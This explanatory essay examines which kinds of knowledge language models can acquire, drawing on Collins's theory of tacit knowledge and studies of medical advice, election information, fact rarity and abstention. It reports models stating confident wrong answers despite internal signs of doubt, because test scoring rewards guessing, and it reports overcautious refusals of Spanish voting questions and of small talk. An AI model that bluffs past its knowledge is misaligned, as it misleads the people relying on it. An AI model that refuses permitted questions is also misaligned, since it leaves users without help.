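A journal's rank is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality. The trained models may have learned which topics the top journals currently favour, and the experts had no similar set of labelled examples to practise on. The table also understates the general models' ability. When Gong and colleagues showed models two articles and asked which came from the higher tier, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7 per cent of the time without special training, and a trained model 84.3 per cent. The general models could often tell the better idea from the worse one,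 but mostly had not learned where this community draws the lines between tiers.

Those lines move over time. The model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 did clearly worse than the same model trained on recent ones, and it gave the top rating about 50% more often than it should have. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards as more researchers competed for space. Collins's out-of-date answer about underground detectors was a similar mistake. The experiment fits his claim that a community keeps revising its knowledge, but it fits less well with his claim that a learner must take part in the community, since training on newer records corrected much of the error.

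The choice of record also affects what a model learns. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes models trained on 720,341 pairs of papers, in which the paper with more citations is labelled the better one. Gong and colleagues object to this measure because citations take years to build up and depend on the journal's prestige and the author's connections, none of which a reviewer is judging when an idea is new.

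### Deciding which experiment to run

Researchers use a similar kind of judgement when they decide what to try next. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (June 2025) reported that leading models such as o3 did no better than chance at predicting which of two AI research ideas would work better. Training on past results helps. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model with eight billion parameters whose accuracy on such pairs rose from 20 to 77 per cent after training. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so part of that rise probably came from learning how to answer the question at all.

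Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models choose whole series of experiments. On eight new problems in AI research, a model proposed experiments, a separate program ran them, and the model read the results and decided what to do next. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt. That attempt took an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same result (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

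A computer checks whether an AI experiment worked, and no community has to approve the result, so this success is weaker evidence about collective knowledge than it might seem. These problems came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the advantage of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, over the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The experts had worked with the score available, so the 0.54 figure is unfair to the model.

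Models were also worse than the experts at deciding when to believe a result. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between repeats of the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Textbooks recommend repetition, so the model's training data almost certainly included that advice. Knowing when the advice matters is closer to what an apprentice learns from a sceptical supervisor, though a developer could probably also teach it by penalising false discoveries during training.

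### Does a community know anything?

Turner doubts that communities hold knowledge at all, which affects how to interpret these experiments. One physicist may ignore a fringe journal because a supervisor once laughed at it, and another because of an afternoon wasted on one of its papers. On Turner's view, saying that they share tacit knowledge names the similarity in their behaviour without explaining it.

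In the 2024 paper, Collins calls human intelligence a property of societies rather than of individuals. He compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid around it. People's fluency likewise depends on the society around them, and he says that most of what a brain does is extract knowledge from the groups it belongs to. He can therefore accept that the two physicists learned in different ways, because what they have in common comes from the group. Turner could answer that a liquid has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, while a group's judgement appears only in what its members do.

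The evidence on management experts could support both Collins and Turner. The experts' individual ratings agreed hardly better than chance, yet a model could learn from the record of decades of decisions by people like them. Collins might see this as knowledge that the institution has and no single member does. Turner could say that the combined choices of many people with slightly different habits form a steady pattern that nobody planned.

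Turner and Collins would probably disagree more about what a machine needs. If Turner is right that contact is enough, recorded decisions with regular corrections might provide that contact. If Collins is right, a machine that isn't part of the group should keep falling behind. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a language model among the gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did. They expect it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as Collins does.

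An experiment could separate the two views. One model would get everything a research group writes, including its reviews and decisions, updated weekly. A second would get the same documents and also sit in on the group's meetings, where members could correct it. Both would then predict which new papers the group would take seriously over the following year. If the second model still predicted more accurately however many documents the first received, that would be good evidence for Collins's view that the written record is not enough.

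## Which requests for advice should be expected to go wrong?

Collins's categories sort knowledge, but a person who wants advice may not know what kind of knowledge a good answer needs. The categories will help that person only if someone can use them to predict, before seeing a model's answer, which requests it is likely to get wrong.

### Four questions about a request

One way to turn the distinctions into predictions is to ask four questions about any request:

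- Which kind of knowledge does a good answer need?
- Has that knowledge left traces in text, including records of what experts decided?
- Can someone check the result, and how soon?
- Must the user supply something that only an observer on the spot would notice?

The question about kinds of knowledge comes from Collins. The others are based on what later experiments on models have suggested, so the procedure both applies his theory and goes beyond it. It has not been validated. Nobody has shown that two people would classify the same request in the same way, or that models fail more often where the procedure predicts they will.

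Here are its predictions for four requests to a text-trained model. A lemma is a smaller result used to prove a larger one.

| | A legal deadline | A noise in an engine | How a local planning committee will read an application | A lemma to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of knowledge | Explicit | Explicit (possible causes) and somatic (recognising the sound) | Collective | Explicit, plus skill from practice |
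| Traces in text | Laws and official guidance, which vary by place and change | Manuals and forum posts, with vague words for sounds | Policies, minutes and past decisions, but few of the real reasons | Many finished proofs, few failed attempts |
| Check | Minutes, on an official page | Days, once a mechanic finds the fault | Months, when the committee votes | Quick with a proof checker, slower by hand |
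| What the user must notice | Little, beyond when a notice arrived | What the noise is like and when it stops | Who objects, and how members reacted to similar plans | Nothing |
| Predicted failure | Uncommon: an old rule, or one from another place | A long list of causes, or a confident guess from one word | Treating published policy as if it settled the outcome | Uncommon: a gap in the argument, or a proof of a slightly different statement |
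| How it would show | The official page gives another date | Two different noises get the same diagnosis because the user calls both "knocking" | The model misses the cases where members depart from policy | The checker rejects the proof, or the formal statement doesn't match the lemma |

The planning committee should give a model the most trouble. Its local councillors decide whether somebody may build, and they consider things their policies leave out, such as how angry the neighbours are. Gong and colleagues were able to train a model on thousands of articles that journal editors had accepted, but a small town's committee may decide only a few dozen disputed applications a year, so a model trained on all of them would have little to learn from.

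Diagnosing an engine noise is a mixed case. Mechanics have written a lot about which faults cause which noises, but the driver has to describe the noise in words. A system that accepts recordings could avoid the need for a description. A text-trained model could still ask whether the noise speeds up with the engine, which a driver without training can judge.

Collins and Thorne similarly distinguish between whole sciences. In what they call applicable science, the research is finished or nearly finished and people can use the results without arguing about them, whereas in policy-related sciences the arguing never stops. Their example is the science of Covid lockdowns, which has to take into account whether people will obey the rules and how closing schools affects children. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute to such a science, because the judgements depend on moral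 codes and social context. A health official who asks a model for the standard dose of a vaccine, and then whether to close the schools, should therefore trust the second answer much less, even if it is worded just as confidently.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) examines attempts to predict models' test scores from written descriptions of the tests. Of the 100 largest prediction errors, 32 per cent involved underestimating how mistakes build up over several steps, and 22 per cent involved assuming that a model's general ability carries over equally well to different tasks. Predictions based on the four questions could also underestimate how mistakes build up, because none of them covers how many steps the advice involves.

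### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Evans and Paul Newbury published a list of 13 kinds of failure in language models, with an example of each. They trace these failures mainly to where models get their information. Three of the kinds are failures of reflexivity, four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

Reflexivity here means judging your own knowledge before you make a claim, which Collins and Thorne say people do and language models don't. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), they think people develop a "classroom sensibility" early in life, which teaches them to judge whether information is reliable and when to admit uncertainty. They think models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have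 a reliable basis.

The differences between kinds of knowledge explain these failures fairly well. Knowing when to admit ignorance depends partly on collective tacit knowledge, since a guess that is welcome in a pub quiz is unacceptable on a neonatal ward. But a model could also learn to guess from how its answers are scored in training, if a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer. A developer could then reduce the guessing by changing the scoring, without giving the model the kind of social experience people have growing up.

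Failures of interaction only sometimes come from gaps in the model's knowledge. A nurse who explains a diagnosis to a frightened parent watches for signs that the parent has misunderstood, and a model that lacks this social sense will misjudge some users. But a conversation can also fail because the user leaves something out or misreads a good answer, even when the model has all the knowledge it needs.

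A lack of time spent in a community hardly explains simple technical mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word. The rule for counting is fully explicit, and the usual explanation for the mistake is that a model receives tokens, which are often whole words, instead of letters. Time in a community would not change that. It also isn't obvious why such a mistake should have the same main cause as a failure to admit ignorance.

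So the kinds of knowledge explain three of the 13 kinds of failure fairly well, four in part, and the other six hardly at all. This count doesn't measure how often each failure happens, and a rare technical slip may matter less to users than constant overconfidence.

The researchers also worry that whoever trains or modifies a model can shape its answers for political or commercial reasons. Collins and Thorne point out that overriding a program is much easier for a developer than changing a person's mind. None of the four questions would reveal this, so someone asking about a politically sensitive subject would also need to ask who stands to gain from a particular answer.

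### Good models, poor results

Asking a model to recognise a common illness from a written description seems safe, because doctors have described the usual symptoms many times and a later diagnosis can confirm or refute the answer.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial that tested 1,298 people on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in spring 2024) or, in the control group, any source they chose.

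| | Models working alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified relevant conditions | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. "Models that did well alone" overstates the result in the second row, where the models chose the right course of action only slightly more than half the time.

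The four questions would not have predicted a 60-point loss in identifying conditions. The models had the medical knowledge, because they could use it when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. The scenarios also supplied the symptoms, so nobody had to notice them on the spot. Bean and colleagues report that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures.

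*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop largely to users giving the models incomplete or misleading information. If so, the missing information resembles relational tacit knowledge, but the patient holds it. Someone with a headache could easily mention that it started within seconds, but may not know that a doctor would want to hear it. Collins noticed that experts, too, sometimes don't know what others need to hear.

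Breda's team at Google tested the remedy. They invited users of the Fitbit health app to discuss their symptoms with a system built on Google's Gemini, and randomly assigned 13,917 of them to one of five versions. In the basic version, the user led the conversation. Two versions asked questions based on the standard ones doctors learn, and two chose their own questions. Each version ended by listing possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted the list as correct if its top five included the diagnosis the user had received from a clinician.

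The versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the basic version, which had not been told to ask questions. Those that used a standard list of questions written by doctors were right 78 per cent of the time, and those that chose their own were right 72 per cent of the time, a difference that could be chance. Deciding what to ask next is a practical skill that medical students learn with patients, yet the model's own questions worked about as well as the doctors' list.

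The researchers relied on self-reported diagnoses from 1,228 participants and tested their own company's system. They also measured whether the system's list was correct, while Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded after using a model. A better interview gets more information from the user, but the user can still misunderstand or ignore the answer.

The question about the user is therefore too narrow. It should cover whether the user knows which facts matter and can act on the answer, as well as whether they must observe something. This change comes after the Oxford trial's results, so the trial still counts as a failure the procedure did not predict. The wider question might have helped predict some of the trouble that beginners had with models in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

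### Wrong about the date of an election

Chatbots often got voting rules wrong in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, though these rules should be easier to advise on than medicine. They are explicit, election offices publish them, and the voter needs to supply little more than an address.

The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. To make the questions realistic, the researchers worded them using Google's search suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 per cent, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

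NPR covered the test in early November, in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). A summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that one of the errors concerned Michigan's 4th congressional district. Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could have registered too late.

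This is a failure of explicit knowledge, the easiest kind for a machine to acquire under Collins's categories. The rules are still difficult because they vary from place to place, and legislatures and courts change them. Missing web access is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the products generally cited sources, giving about 1.57 million citations in 151,872 answers across the whole project, or roughly ten per answer. Some errors may have come from finding the wrong page or misreading the right one.

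Gardner reports that accuracy depended more on the product than on the question, which is a problem for any procedure that starts from the request. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had compared those answers with answers from the website and found them similar. Whoever is right, the products were given the same questions, so differences this large must come from how companies build and run them.

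The researchers also got a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32 per cent of their voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong date, but it leaves Spanish-speaking voters with less help. The questions require the same knowledge in both languages, so the kind of knowledge can't explain the gap. A shortage of official pages in Spanish might explain it, since only 15 per cent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

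Other tests also found high error rates:

- In 2024 the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson put election questions to five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and half the answers were inaccurate, as Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* recalls.
- In May 2026 nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
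- A study that Nix (2026) covered in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated.

These tests used different questions and standards, so their figures don't form a trend.

Chatbots did much better against foreign propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists checked how often AI products and search engines exposed users to falsehoods spread by foreign states. Chatbots with web search did so less often than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. Propaganda and polling dates both call for explicit knowledge. Chatbots probably did better on propaganda because many writers rebut a falsehood prominent enough for a state to promote, while few people write about one district's registration deadline.

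### How rare is the fact?

A simpler predictor of errors may be how often a fact appears in the training text. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested this on nanochat, a small model whose training text is public, by counting the documents that contained each answer. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers in at least 51 documents as for answers in one to five. Accuracy also rose with frequency when the model was given supporting text along with the question, so supplying documents doesn't completely remove the disadvantage of a rare fact.

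Rarity affects large models differently. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated what a model has stored from what it can recall. They counted a fact as stored if, in at least one of two tasks, the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly. Two of these questions gave the answer and asked for the subject, because a model might be able to name the club where Oasis played its first gig but not the band that played its first gig at that club.

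GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without reasoning at length. Popular and rare facts differed by a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 per cent in recall. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

The definitions exaggerate the contrast, because passing one test out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. Suppose a model has a 98 per cent chance of passing each test on a popular fact and a 90 per cent chance on a rare one, and the tests are independent. Then 99.96 per cent of the popular facts and 99 per cent of the rare ones would count as stored, but only 92 per cent of the popular facts (0.98⁴) and 66 per cent of the rare ones (0.9⁴) would count as known. A modest difference in ability would look like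 a small gap in storage and a large gap in recall. The tests aren't really independent, so this can't fully explain the contrast. The gains from reasoning also suggest that models hold facts they fail to produce.

The figures also come from facts that should not change over time and that were taken from one of the most widely used sources of training text. A district's voting rules may change, and they may not appear in such a widely used source.

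For explicit facts, rarity predicts what a model will get wrong better than the kind of knowledge does. Rarity may also explain some failures that look collective, such as the trouble models had with norms about reading a newspaper in the study by Eriksson and colleagues. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, include cultural knowledge in the infrequent knowledge on which models keep failing. But *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot, and suggests that it may also matter when in training a fact appears and how the text refers to the people or things involved.

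### How recently did it change?

Text can mislead a model about a rule that has changed, even when there is plenty of it. Suppose ten web pages a year mention a registration deadline that stayed the same for nine years and changed a year ago. The training text then contains 90 pages with the old date and ten with the new one. A model that ignores the age of the pages would give the old date a probability of 0.9, and might state it confidently.

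*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six small open models whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. Llama 2, the model with the earliest end date, gave more outdated answers and more invented ones than any other. This is partly a result of how the comparison was set up, because a model with an earlier end date has more years of later questions to get wrong.

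A user can't look up the end date of a model's training data and trust everything before it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial end date, possibly because different stages of training used text from different periods. Web search helps only if the system recognises that the answer may have changed. This is obvious when someone asks for the latest election result, but less so when they ask about the usual medicine for a complaint, even if the guidance changed last spring.

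Recency best predicts outdated answers. Checking for it would identify the legal deadline in the table as a risk, even though the deadline would seem safe judged by the kind of knowledge alone. Recency would not have predicted the Oxford result, because the scenarios did not depend on recent events.

### Can training score the answer?

The best predictor of whether a model can prove a new lemma is whether somebody can score proofs during training. Recency and rarity are poor guides, since a new lemma has never appeared in any text. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable if it has a definite right answer to compare with, as in mathematics or working code. For other tasks, developers have to reward answers that people, or a model trained on people's preferences, rate highly.

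According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a scoring program is nearly free, gives the same score every time, and is harder to game than a learned judge, provided that passing the check is really the goal. No such program exists for the planning committee. A rater can judge whether advice about an application sounds sensible but can't tell how the councillors will vote, so post-training may improve the advice's tone more than its accuracy.

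*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict which jobs AI can learn, rating work tasks from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions. One dimension ranges from results that a fixed procedure can verify to results that depend on contested professional judgement. Another is how much of the situation and its context is observable, which is similar to the question about what only someone on the spot would notice.

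Scoring explains the progress in mathematics better than Collins's categories do. The categories are more useful for failures that more text or scoring may not fix, such as missing a vein or misjudging a committee's unstated standards when there are few past decisions to learn from. Spangher and colleagues found a gap of this kind in readers' votes on stories.

Answers about legal deadlines are also easy to score, yet models still get them wrong. Practice on scored problems builds reasoning skill that a model can apply to a lemma it has never seen, but the model can't use that skill to work out a date that a legislature chose. It must have learned the current deadline in training or look it up on the right page.

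## Can a model detect that a question is beyond its knowledge?

If a system has neither learned the current voter registration deadline nor found it on an official page, it should not give a voter a date. Researchers call this abstention, which means declining to answer all or part of a question because the system lacks the knowledge. To abstain at the right times, a model needs some way to distinguish supported answers from fabricated ones. Collins wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT produces fabrications as fluently as facts, so fluency is not a reliable way to distinguish them.

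Judging whether it knows a particular answer, such as a deadline, is a different task for a model from judging whether its training could have taught it to answer that kind of question, such as how a planning committee will vote. A model can fail to recall a date that appeared many times in its training text, and it can readily answer a question about councillors whose real reasons nobody recorded. Almost all the research so far concerns the first task.

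### Three ways to catch a guess

The simplest test is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct, and the same holds at other levels of confidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right.

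Another method is to ask the same question several times. A model usually picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so its answers should vary more when it is guessing than when it has learned the answer well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

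In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turned this into a procedure. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers tested this on 4,326 short factual questions. Their published scores give the shares of wrong answers below to within about a percentage point.

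| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed 7 to 13 percentage points of right ones. It helped Claude Opus 4.5 less, perhaps because that model already declined about a third of the questions without it and tended to repeat its remaining errors.

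Asking a model the same question twice and comparing the answers does not catch errors that the model repeats. If a model has a 0.9 probability of giving an old registration deadline, it will give that deadline twice in a row 81 per cent of the time, and the wrong answer will pass the check. Agreement shows that the model's answers are stable, which is only indirect evidence that they are true.

Researchers can also look inside the model. One common technique is to run it on answerable and unanswerable questions and record the numbers that one of its layers computes for each question. Researchers average these numbers within each group and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction in the model's internal space, and a new question's position along that direction shows which group it resembles. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning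 models, which write out their working before they answer, internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Such a signal may have little to do with knowledge, though. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers derived a direction from question-answering tests and added it to models' internal activity. Abstention rose to between 88 and 98 per cent on questions that were subjective, ambiguous or about fast-changing facts, but also to between 64 and 90 per cent on small talk. One model replied to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context. The direction seems to control abstention in general. Reading signals like this also requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial product don't have.

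### Why guessing pays

Some false answers come from learning to predict text, before any post-training. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified case of arbitrary facts such as birthdays, that the rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a model without post-training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes a calibrated model and error-free text, so errors in real text could push the rate higher.

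Post-training could teach the model to abstain on these facts, but the usual way of scoring models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, gave some credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, so they select for models that guess.

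According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so post-training on their preferences rewards making up a plausible answer more than admitting ignorance.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive, and the right size for it follows from a short calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence we want the model to have before it answers. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect a score of

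*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers. Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying through by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and adding *pt* to both sides leaves *p* > *t*. So the model gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*.

With a threshold of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and abstaining scores zero. At 80 per cent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70 per cent, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. Ordinary marking sets the threshold at zero, so wrong answers lose no points and any guess is worthwhile.

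The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were tested on the same 4,326 questions. o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, and declined hardly any. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, with −5 out of 100 against −56 for o4-mini.

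Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in the question itself, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When they tried this on the four models in the table, all of them abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the agreement check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, worse than a program that always answered "I don't know." Newer models have since replaced all four.

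Developers can build the same rule into training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a method in which each prompt includes a sentence that sets the reward for "I don't know" between 0.2 and 0.8, so the model is trained to adjust its caution to the stakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is true, but abstaining helps only if the model is uncertain when it should be.

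### Questions that nobody could answer

If a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give when the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, a model should ask what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some, like this one, lack a necessary detail. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, leave the user's intention unclear, or concern facts that may have changed since training. The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and used another language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. This judge was 88 per cent accurate on a human-labelled sample.

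Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to almost none on a set drawn from clinical interviews. Model size made little difference. Versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models' rate of abstention on questions they couldn't answer was 24 per cent lower on average. It was lower even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were stronger. When the researchers removed information needed to solve a problem, the models often invented it and gave a solution anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on problems with clear-cut answers, which has also made models so good at mathematics. If every training problem can be solved, a model is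 never rewarded for recognising one that can't.

A written instruction on when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them much more likely to decline questions they should have answered.

The models in that study are now old, but later work has found much the same. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained than their ordinary counterparts did. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. Rewarding shorter reasoning helped them abstain.

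*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on primary research about the Arctic. Each question was asked with and without the correct option, and the models could always abstain. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. When the correct option was present, abstention rates ranged from 0 to 63 per cent across the models. A model that abstains often may therefore look careful but still be poor at recognising when care is needed. The test can't show whether a model would volunteer its doubts in conversation, and it didn't cover unpublished knowledge, since all the answers were in published papers.

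### Do models assess their own expertise?

At least some language models do judge their own knowledge before they answer, so Collins and Thorne's claim that language models don't is wrong if taken literally.

The best evidence that a model can detect when a question is beyond its knowledge comes from GPT-5-mini. By default, the model answered 37 per cent of a set of factual questions and got 43 per cent of those right. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered nearly all the questions, but its total of right answers rose by only about 6 percentage points. If it did as well as before on the questions it had answered the first time, it got only about 9 per cent of the others right. A model that abstained at random would have done equally well on both groups. GPT-5-mini was evidently separating the questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't before it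 replied.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that models often have some measure of their own ignorance and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning models' working than in their final answers, which were still definite. This evidence is less direct than the internal signals, because written working may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The negative scores at high penalties are also hard to reconcile with sound self-assessment.

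The dispute is then about the cause. The Cardiff group blames the lack of a "classroom sensibility", but Kalai and colleagues think classrooms teach nearly the opposite, because exams reward bluffing, and that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school. In their account, models are always sitting an exam. The experiments favour this explanation, because stating a different marking scheme changed how often models abstained, without any social education. But the change was too small, and a supporter of Collins could reasonably say that knowing how much doubt a situation calls for does require a social education.

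People aren't reliable at this either, as Collins's mistake about underground detectors shows.

All of this evidence concerns particular answers, mostly short facts, but expertise is broader. A junior doctor who says "you need a surgeon for this" is judging a whole field against their own training, and may do so without considering any particular answer. Whether models can do that is an open question, and good results on factual questions could be misleading about this.

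### How an average hides the worst advice

In a hypothetical example, a system answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them factual and 100 asking for practical advice, and states 90 per cent confidence in every answer.

| Questions | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 900 | 828 | 92% | 90% | −2 points |
| Practical | 100 | 72 | 72% | 90% | +18 points |
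| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The system is perfectly calibrated overall, but only because slight underconfidence on its 900 factual answers cancels out an 18-point overconfidence on practical advice. Someone who asks only practical questions still gets the overconfident answers.

Under the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.75, a system that is 90 per cent sure of each answer should answer everything. Its factual answers score 828 − 72 × 3 = 612 points, but its practical answers score 72 − 28 × 3 = −12, so it would have done better to decline all the practical questions. A sound rule for abstaining gives bad results when the system's confidence is wrong for one kind of question.

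A developer could find the problem by measuring calibration separately for practical advice, but only with enough marked answers. If only ten were marked, a system that is right 72 per cent of the time would get nine or more right in about 18 per cent of such tests, and its confidence would seem justified. If no practical answers were marked, the developer would see only the results for factual questions. The system would look a little too cautious, and training it to sound surer would make the practical advice worse.

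Calibration also doesn't measure whether an answer was worth giving. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always gives its confidence as 0 per cent has no calibration error.

### Could training have taught this?

Fields that rely on tacit knowledge have few answers marked right or wrong. To mark advice about finding a vein, someone must try it on an arm, and the result also depends on the patient and on that person's skill. Developers therefore train and test a model's confidence mostly on explicit knowledge, and nobody knows how reliable that confidence is for tacit knowledge. None of the six situations in *AbstentionBench* concerns skills that people learn through physical practice or by belonging to a community.

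Apart from any problem with marking, the usual signals may also fail here because textbooks can agree with one another and still be incomplete. They broadly agree on how to insert a cannula, but they leave out details such as how little force a real vein needs. A model trained on them will probably give the same answer every time and report high confidence, and an internal detector built from missing facts may not detect the gap. The agreement check, which would catch an invented birthday, has no obvious way to catch an answer that is consistent but incomplete.

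Whether advice is good may depend partly on information that isn't in the conversation, and this is common with practical advice. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, while the model answers about mobiles. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover such cases, because they judge an answer only by the question and the reply.

Some of the most closely related research examines why models are uncertain. *EARS* (2026) cites ConfuseBench, a 2025 test on which models struggled to identify the root cause of their uncertainty. A model that can't tell why it is unsure will probably also have trouble recognising that a question needs knowledge people get only from practice.

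The other methods ignore the large amount people have written about which skills take practice. Nurses write that students must learn cannulation on real patients, and planning consultants warn that committees are unpredictable. A model can learn these warnings as explicit knowledge and repeat them when they apply, without any insight into itself. But writing about what machines can do goes out of date quickly. A model that had learned its limits from text written in September 2025 might have agreed with Aaronson that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper.

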